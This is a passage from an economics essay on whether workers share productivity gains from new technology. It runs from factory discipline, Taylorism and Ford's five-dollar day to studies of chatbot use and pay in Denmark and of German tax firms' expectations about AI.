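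This comparison is stronger evidence than the story of record-playback because similar machines were used under different rules. However, Norway differs from Massachusetts in other ways too, and Noble knew Kongsberg from a visit and correspondence, not from production records. The comparison also weakens the idea that a machine's design determines who controls it. In his longer account, *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), Noble likewise argued that alternative technologies reflect changes in power and do not bring them about on their own.

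Critics doubted that the aircraft industry was typical. In an exchange about the book with the journalist James Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, the president of a machine-tool software company, wrote that large aerospace bureaucracies accounted for fewer than 10% of numerical control installations. Most of the rest were in small workshops, where he thought the machines raised skill. Kuttner had a commercial interest, but Fallows, who had reviewed the book and admired its history, was also unpersuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

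### Marglin, Landes and the first factories

Economic historians have had the same argument about the factory itself. Before factories, merchants in Britain used a system called putting-out, supplying wool or cotton to families who spun or wove it at home and were paid by the piece. The usual explanation for its decline is that water and steam power needed large buildings. The economist Stephen Marglin disputed this in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974). *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production*, a reprinted part of that essay, argues that factories succeeded because they let employers decide how long and how hard people worked.

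The best evidence that employers wanted control comes from factories that used the same tools as cottages. Wool spinners used the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine with many spindles, in both until well into the nineteenth century. Benjamin Gott, one of the great Yorkshire mill owners, ran his spinning and weaving rooms without power for a quarter of a century and apparently made a satisfactory profit. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had a spinning machine with rollers about thirty years before Richard Arkwright made a fortune from a very similar one, but theirs failed for lack of worker discipline. One of their licensees complained that half his people hadn't come to work, and his mill manager hung up handkerchiefs as prizes for the girls who spun the most.

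Putting-out also let workers take more time off when their pay rose, which suited them but hurt the merchants. In 1749 Parliament required woollen workers to return finished goods within 21 days, and in 1777 it cut the limit to eight. Some workers also kept part of the material. Marglin concludes that the factory produced more because people worked more, and that stopping the theft only moved income from workers to employers. Neither is a gain in efficiency as economists define it, which is more output from the same inputs.

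The historian David Landes replied to Marglin in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986). As Berg recounts it, Landes agreed that employers wanted discipline but argued that this wasn't enough to bring about factories, because cottage work was so cheap that only powered machines could compete with it. Marglin's own sources partly support Landes, since workshops full of handlooms existed but were never the main way of weaving cotton. Wool spinning fits Marglin's argument better, because it had largely moved into factories by 1803, when the basic machine was still the hand-powered jenny.

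Berg criticizes both Landes and Marglin. Landes thought there was virtually no resistance to the early textile machines, but in 1779 rioters attacked ten factories, and Arkwright defended his mill at Cromford with cannon. Marglin wrote about factory discipline but neglected the machine, which can set the pace of work more effectively than any foreman. Berg adds that neither considered how Arkwright licensed his spinning machine. The version he patented in 1769 was small and had a handle, and a modern replica spins well, so families could have used it at home. But his partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill, probably to stop people from copying it at home. The machine was therefore tied to factories by a licensing policy rather than by its design, and the policy was probably meant to control copiers more than workers.

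Separating the two explanations requires cases where discipline changed but the tools didn't, and a measure of output for a given amount of effort. *Factory Discipline* (Clark 1994) concludes that discipline succeeded mainly by getting people to work harder, which supports Marglin on how factories made money. But Clark thinks workers in effect hired capitalists to drive them because they lacked the self-control to reach higher earnings alone, so in his view the workers gained too.

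Whether workers chose factory discipline depends on what else they could have done. Factories paid handloom weavers more than they could earn for the same work at home, but about 250,000 cotton weavers stayed in their cottages well into the nineteenth century, on very low pay. For them, at least, the extra money wasn't worth it. Many early factory workers were paupers, discharged soldiers and people driven from their villages by the enclosure of farmland, and they had few alternatives. Others were children, and a theory about buying self-control hardly applies to them. Berg adds that outworkers did better where labour was scarce. Yorkshire's independent clothiers lasted well into the nineteenth century, while the crowded labour market of the East Midlands produced a harsh form of putting-out among its knitters. Bargaining power and control are therefore not entirely separate explanations,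 because employers could more easily control people who had nowhere else to go.

### Skills, resistance and managers with bosses

Critics of Braverman have long objected that skills rise as well as fall. Numerical control created programmers, for example, and skills also rose in Kuttner's small workshops. One answer, which Mikamoto takes from the sociologist John Bellamy Foster, is that Braverman was describing polarisation, in which planning jobs gain skill while working-class jobs lose it. Polarisation is more plausible than a general decline in skill, but it doesn't fit the machine shops that raised their operators' skills.

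Braverman also deliberately left out what workers think and do about their situation. In 1989 Paul Thompson, a British sociologist, recorded the objection that this neglects how workers' resistance changes technology and work. The speed dials in Noble's machine shops show how much that resistance can matter. Andrew Friedman argued that Braverman had mistaken one management strategy for the whole of management. Managers can also give workers some independence and hope they will use it to benefit the firm, a strategy Friedman called responsible autonomy. It suits work that is hard to set out in instructions.

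Thompson's later version of the theory keeps the idea that competition forces employers to find some way of turning paid time into work, but drops the prediction that skills must fall. This deals with the counterexamples, but it also means that evidence about skills can no longer show the theory to be wrong, because employers may respond with strict supervision or with trust, and skills may rise or fall.

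Owners buy managers' time as well as workers', and face the same problem of getting work out of both. When the Air Force promoted its own programming language for machine tools, many aircraft plants resisted because they already had simpler languages that worked. Higher-level managers overruled them for the sake of military contracts. The language was unreliable for years, and because it required large computers and highly trained programmers, it shut smaller firms out of government work. Decisions that moved control from machinists to management thus also moved it from plant managers to headquarters, and from there partly to the Air Force as the customer.

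### AI that learns from the people it replaces

Mikamoto has recently extended this argument. She argues that because workers don't readily give up what they know, employers needed managers to study the work, write the knowledge down and deal with the resistance. AI can collect that knowledge as data while people work, so in her view capital no longer needs managers as go-betweens. Marx used the term "real subsumption" for the stage at which employers reshape the work itself, rather than merely giving orders to people who still know how to do it. Mikamoto claims that AI is real subsumption built directly into production.

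Her examples come from Japan. Nichirei Foods, a frozen-food company, uses a Hitachi system that learns from past plans how to assign staff to production lines, a job that used to require experienced planners. The beer company Kirin built a production-planning system from its records and interviews with skilled workers, in a trade where training a brewer can take ten years or more. Taxis with cameras collect data on where passengers are, and an AI uses the data to direct drivers.

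These cases support only part of the claim. Kirin had to interview its brewers, who could in principle have kept quiet, so the knowledge didn't pass to the company unnoticed. At both manufacturers, managers still use the system but no longer need the expert who used to make the plan. The examples also date from 2017 to 2020 and involve systems that forecast and schedule, not generative AI. Mikamoto herself expects that a new kind of management may appear to make workers follow the AI.

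Generative AI may fit the argument better than her own examples do, since so much office work is already text. A claims handler who corrects an AI's draft decisions all day produces a record of what the AI gets wrong. In Wu and Sundararajan's model, the employee decides how well to train a digital twin and usually holds back. Mikamoto's workers have no such choice, because doing the job trains the system. Which description is right depends on practical matters, such as whether the firm keeps the corrections, whether it may use them for training, and whether staff can do the job well without revealing how. The corrections may not capture much of what a good handler knows.

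Unions and platform workers have begun to bargain over this. Mikamoto reports strikes for control over the algorithms that manage delivery workers, and demands from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, that employers explain in plain language how their systems make decisions. She considers such demands useful but insufficient, because employers have already shaped the knowledge inside these systems for their own purposes. Qin and Cheon are more hopeful about design, and suggest that software could reunite planning and doing, much as the Kongsberg operators did when they edited their own programs.

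### Where the theory and the bargaining account part ways

Bargaining theory can explain much of this. An operator who knows how to program is harder to replace, so locking the controls may raise the firm's share of the gains even if it lowers output. The two accounts differ more clearly on three other points.

If employers' desire for control shapes invention, it creates a bias before any firm has a tool to bargain over. We would then expect more investment in AI that gathers know-how in one place than in equally useful AI that leaves it with staff, and the difference should be largest where workers are well organised. This bias would not show up in the accounts of firms that adopt AI, because the alternatives never reached the market. Finding it would take a history like Noble's, drawing on engineers who remember the version that was dropped.

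The theory also implies that employers and workers keep contesting how hard people work, day to day, even after they settle pay. The gain from a tool should therefore vary with how far people cooperate, even when pay and outside options stay the same. A pilot project with volunteers may then show larger gains than the same tool delivers across a whole workforce that has learned how to control the pace of work.

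Workers can also lose control without losing income. If an AI system takes over the decisions in claims handling, the team might keep its jobs, its pay and its 83% labour share while the power to decide who gets an insurance payment moves to whoever configures the software. The bargaining formula would show no change for those workers. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing firms that use the same AI product and recording who may alter its instructions, overrule its decisions or switch it off. If Noble was right about Lynn and Kongsberg, who holds these powers should depend more on the strength of the workforce than on the software.

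## Who gained when earlier machines changed work?

Four cases give a rough test of whether workers get more of a productivity gain when they are hard to replace or well organised: the mechanisation of cotton in Britain, Frederick Taylor's time studies, Henry Ford's assembly line and the American economy after the Second World War. Output per worker rose a great deal in each case. British cotton workers did not share in the gain until about 1850, while Ford doubled most of his workers' pay less than a year after he installed his first moving assembly line.

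### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Cotton-spinning machines made weavers better off at first. Spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century but only 300 by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Weaving still depended on handlooms, so the abundance of cheap yarn made weavers scarce. Between about 1780 and 1800 they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and many spinners who had lost their work switched to it.

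Then weavers' average weekly pay collapsed, from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Prices changed much less, so by 1820 weavers could buy less than half of what they had bought in 1806. Contemporaries thought weavers were also working much harder by the 1830s, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Workers in the cotton factories earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, so after allowing for prices they gained nothing from their machines.

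It seems likely that handloom weavers' pay first fell because newcomers made weavers less scarce, and that the power loom, which wove cloth by machine in factories, then ended any chance of a recovery. The power loom is the usual explanation for the fall, but the dates don't fit very well. Most of the fall had happened by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,150 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers, and early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. The number of handloom weavers had grown by about 56,000 since 1806, although pay was falling. By the mid-1820s, a power loom wove up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom.

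Weavers also had little bargaining power. The law prevented workers from bargaining together, while factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit another mill nearby. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Weavers were paid by the piece, so they gained nothing by working slowly. They petitioned Parliament and protested, and their anger fed the demand for political reform. In 1819 the Manchester authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

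The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that same year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably persuaded him, although nobody has found direct proof.

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation starts from the difference between average and marginal productivity. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, so average output per worker rose sharply. But an employer's demand for labour depends on the marginal product, which is how much one more worker would add. Once a mill has enough people to mind its looms, one more adds very little. Wages can still rise if the industry grows fast enough to need many more people, as weaving did when spinning became cheap, or if new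 technology creates new tasks. They argue that new tasks appeared on a large scale only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair and clerical work. Workers also gained the vote and the right to organise in the later nineteenth century, and Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that the new tasks would have been enough to raise wages without those rights.

They think the same two conditions apply to AI. They expect workers to do as badly as the weavers did, or worse, if companies use AI mainly to automate tasks and monitor staff. Workers are more likely to share the gains if companies use it to give them better information and create new tasks.

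### Engels' pause and the dispute over its size

Most British workers did better than the weavers, but their pay still grew slowly for decades. Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused English industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. He also estimates that the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

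Allen's explanation rests on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace people. A value above 1 means they replace people readily, and a value below 1 means each needs the other. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810, partly because each new city job also required housing and other buildings. In his model, an invention that makes workers more productive has the same effect as adding workers, all of whom need equipment. Capital became scarce, so its owners took a larger share of income. This can happen even if workers aren't in a weak position and machines don't replace them.

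They also saved about a fifth of that income, whereas workers on average saved nothing. Investment grew from about 6% of national output in 1760 to about 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. When Allen reran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But population growth alone could not have caused the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages were rising.

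On this account, the unequal gains paid for the investment that ended the pause. But that depends on the low elasticity, meaning that machines were poor substitutes for workers. If machines could do most of what people do, building more of them would not make workers scarce.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the size and the dates of the pause. With newer estimates of national output, he finds that output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27%, so wages still lagged, but by much less. The 27% figure adjusts pay for the prices of what workers bought, mostly food and rent. Employers care about the price of what they sell, because that determines how much of their revenue goes on wages. Adjusted for the prices of everything Britain produced, the same wages rose by 40%, almost as much as output per worker, because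 British cotton goods were becoming cheaper much faster than bread.

The choice of price index makes a large difference to the labour share:

| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

Allen and Crafts agree for 1800 because Crafts used Allen's figure as his starting point. In Crafts's estimates, the labour share fell in the late eighteenth century and had recovered by about 1830. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while landowners' share fell from 22% to 8.5%. If he is right, capitalists gained mostly at the expense of landowners. Some of the gain also went to customers abroad, who paid less and less for British cloth.

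Crafts thinks there was little gain to share. Output per worker grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam power contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830. He therefore considers the industrial revolution a poor guide to what would happen if AI raised productivity quickly.

Allen's paper came out too early to answer Crafts, but it does answer an earlier critic, the historian Gregory Clark. Allen still found a pause in real wage growth when he used Clark's price index, although it was smaller. Crafts has better output data, so the claim that profits doubled at workers' expense now looks doubtful. But in both Allen's and Crafts's estimates, living standards lagged behind output for decades. Crafts also accepts that mechanisation devastated the handloom weavers, whose numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, so a steady national labour share doesn't rule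 out severe losses in one trade.

### Taylor and the workers who went slow

American factory workers around 1900, unlike the weavers, could keep their employers from knowing how fast a job could be done. Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, called this "systematic soldiering" and thought it almost universal. He explained that it made sense because employers tended to decide on the most each class of worker should earn in a day, and cut the rate if someone on piecework earned more.

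Suppose a man makes 10 parts a day at 20 cents each and earns $2. He finds a quicker method and makes 15, which earns him $3. The employer decides that $2 is enough for such work and cuts the rate to a little over 13 cents, so the man now has to make 15 parts to earn what he used to get for 10. After two or three cuts like this, Taylor wrote, a worker was likely to hold down his output to prevent another. Older workers taught younger ones not to set records and pressured those who did. Some even held back machines that could have run faster with no extra effort from them. The machinists Noble described were still pacing their work for the same reason in the 1940s.

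Taylor wanted managers to time each movement, work out the quickest method, and pay well above the going rate to workers who followed it. In his best-known example, from the Bethlehem Steel Company, labourers had each been carrying about 12.5 tons of iron a day onto railway cars for $1.15. Taylor had a man with a watch tell a labourer he called Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest. Schmidt then loaded 47.5 tons a day and earned $1.85.

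Schmidt's output rose by 280% and his pay by 61%, so the labour cost of a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents. At the old rate per ton he would have earned $4.37. He received about 22 cents of each extra dollar he would have earned at that rate, and the company kept the rest, minus what it paid the man who timed him. The figures may be exaggerated, as *Automating The Worker*, in the magazine Invention & Technology, calls Taylor's published version "considerably embroidered".

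The raise depended on the employer's goodwill. Workers could bargain as long as only they knew how fast a job could go, but a time study gave that knowledge to the employer, who could later cut the rate. Taylor had two arguments for why employers would keep paying more. The first was that a firm whose workers each make two pairs of shoes a day can afford higher pay than a rival whose workers make one, which is true only until the rival catches up. Second, he thought higher output would mean more jobs. Shoemaking machines had made shoes so cheap that workers who once bought a pair every five years now bought one or two a year, and the industry employed more people than before. Spinning machines had created work in the same way, but the power loom had not.

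### What Ford bought with the five-dollar day

In 1910 about two-thirds of Ford's workers were foremen or skilled mechanics. Over the next few years the company divided the work into simple operations, most of which a newcomer could learn in five to ten minutes, so its workers had little skill to bargain with. It installed its first moving assembly lines in April 1913. By 1914 three-quarters of the workforce was foreign-born, and more than half were recent immigrants from parts of southern and eastern Europe with little industry.

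Ford's workers could still leave, and Raff and Summers (1986) report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* that the company had to hire 50,448 men in 1913 to keep an average of 13,623 at work, a turnover rate of 370%. Most of those who left stopped coming without resigning. On a typical day a tenth of the workforce was absent. A 15% raise in October, along with limits on foremen's power to fire people, reduced turnover only briefly.

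In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised the minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day for workers who qualified. Only men over 22 could qualify, and they later also needed at least six months' service. Company inspectors visited their homes to check that they were clean, sober and saving money. The company called the extra money profit-sharing, which left it free to stop paying if profits fell. So many men came looking for work that the police turned a fire hose on the crowd in freezing weather.

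Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, and absenteeism fell from 10% to 2.5%. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70%. A chassis for the Model T, Ford's only car, cost about $162 to make in December 1913 and $156 a year later, even though its labour cost rose from $17 to $24. Part of the saving was on materials, because Ford was making more of its own parts. Ford had forecast a profit of $20 million for 1914 and expected the plan to cost half of that, but it made almost $32 million. Customers also gained, because the price of a Model T fell from $600 in 1913 to $490 in 1915.

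Lower turnover explains little of this. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a replacement at about $30, which they consider a generous estimate, so the company saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or around 6% of what the raise cost. Other effects of turnover are harder to measure, such as running a shift without knowing how many people would come. Most of the benefit seems to have come from harder work and fewer disruptions. One production foreman remembered that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the pay, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines." On an assembly line, a few people who work slowly or start a dispute can hold up everyone else. The line required less skill from workers but made their cooperation more valuable, and Raff and Summers think the company may have been tacitly bargaining for that cooperation.

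Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Detroit was sliding into a recession in 1914, which by Raff's estimate could account for up to half the fall in turnover, and Ford was still improving its production methods. Economists also disagree about Ford's reasons. Raff and Summers think, with some reservations, that the case supports efficiency-wage theory, which includes the models of hidden effort. In a later solo paper, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff found several versions of the theory implausible as an explanation. Jason Taylor (2003), in *Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?*, accepts that the effects were largely those the theory predicts but questions whether Ford was aiming for them.

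Ford could also afford to pay more. The Model T had 96% of the market for cars costing $600 or less, and the company's annual profits had averaged 118% of its tangible assets over the five years to March 1913. A weaving firm with many competitors had no such surplus to share. Other Detroit carmakers at first kept paying the going rate, but raised pay as they adopted Ford's methods. By 1928, before the car workers' union became important, wages in the industry were almost 40% higher than in the rest of American manufacturing.

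### The United States before and after the 1970s

Productivity in the United States more than doubled from 1947 to 1973, growing by about 3% a year, and pay grew with it for most of the population. From the 1970s onwards, the pay of typical workers grew more slowly than productivity. Nearly everyone agrees that this happened, but they disagree about why.

Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, attributes the sharing of gains to institutions such as unions and the minimum wage. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6% today. Until 1968 the federal minimum wage also rose roughly in step with productivity. Had it continued to, it would now be close to $28 an hour, more than the median worker earns. Baker blames the decline of unions on laws that made it harder for them to collect fees from everyone they represent,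 and on penalties so small that employers can afford to fire organisers illegally. He expects no difficulty in sharing the gains from AI if those policies are reversed, and suggests a shorter working week as one way to share them. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a 2024 report from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, makes a similar case. It blames weak wage growth on policy decisions that gave employers too much power over typical workers, and treats technology as a distraction.

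Baker's best evidence is Canada, which has a similar economy and culture but whose unions have declined far less. That is a good reason to think American law, not technology, caused the decline of American unions. It doesn't show how much of the pay gap the decline explains, which would require comparing pay and productivity in the two countries. The timing also needs explaining, since the law Baker considers most damaging, the Taft-Hartley Act, dates from 1947, the first year of the period in which pay kept up with productivity. Its effects may have taken decades to build up.

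Part of the gap comes from measurement. Studies usually compare a typical worker's pay with output per hour in the whole economy. If executives and specialists get large raises, average pay can keep up with output while the median falls behind. The gap also depends on whether pay includes health insurance and other benefits, and on which price index is used, as with Crafts's figures for Britain. Suppose money wages rise by 50%, the prices of what workers buy rise by 40%, and the prices of what firms sell rise by 30%. Workers' pay has grown by 7% in terms of what it can buy, but by 15% as a cost to employers. These corrections narrow the gap, but they don't help workers whose rent has risen faster than their wages.

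Technology is another possible cause. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the years since 1980 as a period of rapid automation, in which robots and office software reduced the earnings of the people they replaced, and real wages fell sharply for less educated Americans. Crafts cites several studies that attribute much of the recent fall in rich countries' labour share to automation of routine tasks or cheaper machines. But productivity grew quickly before 1973 too, so technical progress alone can't be the cause. The new technology would also have to replace people without creating enough new work.

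Trade could have the same effect. If a firm can buy its parts from a country with lower wages, its workers at home become easier to replace, and if nearby factories close for the same reason, those workers have fewer other places to work. Because trade can increase employers' power, the two are hard to separate.

International evidence gives some support to both kinds of explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson note that inequality has risen in most industrialised countries since the 1980s, which suggests a shared cause such as technology or trade. Differences between countries mean that unions, minimum wages and labour law could also matter. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), a blog post, compares the American divergence to the one in Britain. If Allen's mechanism is the main one today, higher profits should lead to investment that eventually raises wages,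 but if the cause is employers' power, the divergence could continue indefinitely.

### What sharing depended on

| | British weaving, from 1806 | Taylor's iron loaders | Ford, 1913–15 | United States, 1947–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up to 7.5 times higher on a power loom by the mid-1820s | Up 280% | Up 40–70% | Up about 3% a year |
| Pay | Down 69% by 1830 for handloom weavers | Up 61% | Up 114% for those who qualified | Kept pace |
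| Hours and pace | Longer days at home, factory discipline in the mills | A manager timed every lift and rest | Shorter day, faster lines | Legal standard of 40 hours a week |
| What workers could threaten | Very little | Going slow | Leaving, staying away, disrupting the line | Strikes |
| Time until sharing | Until about 1850 | None, but the employer could cut the rate later | Less than a year | Little or none |

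Workers did well when they were scarce, when losing them was expensive, or when they were organised. Weavers earned high pay while they were scarce in the 1790s and lost it when they no longer were. Ford's workers had no union and people queued for their jobs, but an unreliable workforce was very costly to a company with an assembly line. After the war American workers had strong unions and were also scarce, at least by 1968, when unemployment was below 4%. This is roughly what the bargaining formula predicts. It also fits the patent study by Kline and colleagues, in which the raises went to experienced staff who were expensive to replace.

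Four cases can't establish much more than that, because two or three of these conditions often occurred together. Post-war America had strong unions, low unemployment, a rising minimum wage and fast growth at once, so the period doesn't show which mattered most.

The cases are also famous because they were unusual. Weavers became a symbol of the industrial revolution because they were ruined, and Ford made headlines because hardly anyone else suddenly doubled wages. Raff and Summers warn that Ford's technology may make the company highly atypical. Far fewer people remember the spinners who found work in weaving within a few years, or the many workshops where a new machine raised output a little and pay by slightly less. A fairer test would follow every firm that adopted a particular machine, whatever happened to pay.

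## Who has been paid for AI's gains so far?

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) followed the pay of ordinary workers in Denmark as they took up AI chatbots. They surveyed people in eleven occupations where chatbots can save time, including accounting, customer support, journalism, office clerical work, software development and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, sent the invitations. The economists could link each answer to government records of the person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation, so the findings on pay don't depend on anyone's memory.

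### Two years of chatbots in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2024, the difference was close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages, and they could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps already existed when ChatGPT was released, so chatbots can't have caused them.

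The result was the same for people who should have gained most, such as those who used a chatbot every day or said it saved them more than an hour a day. It also held across occupations. The records show no measurable gain for software developers and marketing staff, who bargain individually and report large time savings, or for teachers, whose pay is set by collective agreements. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings, which matches the records.

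Most of the saved time went back into work. Among users, 85% said they spent it on other tasks and about 30% on more of the same task, while fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. (The answers overlap, and some people may not have wanted to admit to the breaks.)

Employers get more work for the same pay, which looks like a gain for them, but part of the extra work exists only because of AI. Checking AI output and dealing with AI ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of them. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it looking for AI-written homework, neither the teacher nor the school gains.

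Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell whether owners gained, because their data on firms' finances stop in 2022. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut or add hours by more than 2% compared with others, and their wage bills stayed flat, so owners weren't saving on labour. If owners gained, it was by having more or better work to sell.

There is also little evidence in the records that firms with chatbots have stopped hiring beginners. Early-career jobs have become scarcer in several of the eleven occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Even on the most pessimistic estimate, those workplaces would account for only 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This comparison would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to arrive but were not yet using it.

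### How much could a 3% gain add to pay?

The 2025 version of the Danish study put the average time saving at about 3% and pass-through to pay at 3% to 7%. The main text of the 2026 version gives neither figure. Instead, it reports users' own estimates that AI raised their pay by 0% to 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer, which is about a tenth of the percentage of time they save.

If chatbots save 3% of working time, passing on the whole gain would raise pay by only about 3%, or $30 a week for a claims handler earning $1,000. The records rule out an average effect above 2%, or $20, so workers probably didn't receive the full amount. But the records would look much the same whether workers had received nothing or half. If workers received 3% to 7% of the gain, the claims handler would get between 90 cents and $2.10 more a week, far too little to detect in data where the earnings changes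 of similar workers have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points.

The heavy users are more informative. Someone who finishes eight hours' work in seven is about 14% more productive, so if their employer passed on even half of that gain, their pay would rise by about 7%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of such a raise. However, they relied on workers' own estimates of the time saved, and they cite experiments in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

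The researchers find the result surprising. In a competitive labour market, a worker who becomes more productive without the employer's help should be able to get higher pay, because a rival employer would pay for that productivity. Employers who never endorsed chatbots may be reluctant to reward their use, but that doesn't explain why staff whose employers encouraged it got no extra pay. Workers may be content with the same wage because their job has become easier or more interesting, in which case they have received part of the gain in a form that payroll records don't show.

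The pay formula suggests another reason. Anyone can open a chatbot, so a worker who uses one may produce more without becoming harder to replace. If workers get a small share of the surplus and their outside option doesn't change, a raise of a fraction of a percent is about what the formula predicts.

Comparing users with non-users would miss any change that affected both groups equally, such as chatbots lowering pay across a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the eleven occupations kept a steady share, about 20%, of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Also, 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. A large hidden effect by the end of 2024 therefore seems unlikely, but the records end there and AI has improved a great deal since.

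### The Danes who changed occupation

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes over about two years. Many moved into IT support or office work, where people can often choose their own tools and need no formal qualification. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such pattern among teachers and accountants, who need years of education.

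It is hard to say how much of the 12 points AI explains. People often change occupation for better pay even without AI, and the comparison group is everyone else in work, most of whom did not switch. Only about 3 of the 12 points come from moving into occupations that generally pay more. The survey also reached only people who held one of the eleven jobs in mid-2024, so it missed anyone who had already left those occupations for something worse. To look for such people, Humlum and Vestergaard followed staff who had been at each workplace before chatbots arrived. Those staff lost no more hours where the employer encouraged chatbots than elsewhere.

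There is some reason to think chatbots helped. Before November 2022, the people who would later use chatbots were no more likely to be changing occupation than those who wouldn't. The effect was also about three times as large for daily users as for users on average. But changing occupation could instead have led people to use chatbots, because people new to a job have more questions to ask.

Either way, the movers got a new salary by changing jobs, while those who stayed were waiting for a raise. In the pay formula's terms, the movers used their outside option.

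### What German tax advisers expected to keep

The Danish data show what workers received but not what employers intended. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked employers directly in *Beliefs about Bots*, a survey of 1,736 German tax advisory firms between November 2024 and April 2025. Respondents first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations computers could already do. A random three-quarters of them then saw expert estimates for some or all of the four. The experts estimated that computers could do 100% of core tasks for tax clerks, who do bookkeeping and payroll, and 62% for tax advisers. Nearly all respondents had guessed lower, and those who saw all four expert estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

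Who saw the estimates was random, so later differences between the groups show the effect of seeing them. The table gives what firms expected without the estimates and how much seeing them changed those expectations.

| Expected change in | Without the news | Effect of the news |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Profit | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Wages | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Costs | +1.7% | −0.6 points (could be zero) |

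How the gains are split between workers and owners depends heavily on the firm's accounts, because the 0.3% is a percentage of wages and the 2.6% is a percentage of profit. An invented firm with revenue of 100 might pay 50 in wages and make 25 in profit. An extra 0.3% on wages is 0.15, and an extra 2.6% on profit is 0.65, so workers would get 0.15 of the total 0.80, or about 19%. The table shows how this share varies across three invented firms with the same revenue.

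| Wage bill | Profit | Extra wages | Extra profit | Workers' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 32% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 19% |
| 30 | 60 | 0.09 | 1.56 | 5% |

The last row fits the survey best. Revenue rises by 1.6 in every row, but extra wages and extra profit add up to roughly that only in the last. In the others, much of the new revenue would have to go on other costs, which respondents did not expect to rise. A profit of 60 isn't absurd, because many of these practices are small and owned by the advisers, whose own income comes out of profit. Still, people don't draw up accounts before answering a survey, so the figures needn't add up exactly.

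Owners in this profession are unusually free to keep gains. A government fee schedule fixes prices for many standard services, and professional rules limit entry and advertising, so rivals can't easily force fees down. Brüll and colleagues conclude that firms expect to earn more by having each employee serve more clients. The news raised expected revenue per hour by 7.3 points for tax clerks and 3.6 points for tax advisers, but didn't change plans to hire or dismiss people.

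German tax clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023, which might have been expected to produce larger raises. One explanation is that the experiment changed an employer's beliefs about automation but not what rival firms would pay, so it captures only the first part of the pay formula, the worker's share of extra value. If all tax firms came to the same view, raises could be larger because firms competed for clerks, or smaller because they decided they needed fewer. Fixed pay scales may also have limited raises, since they cover most tax occupations, although firms can add bonuses.

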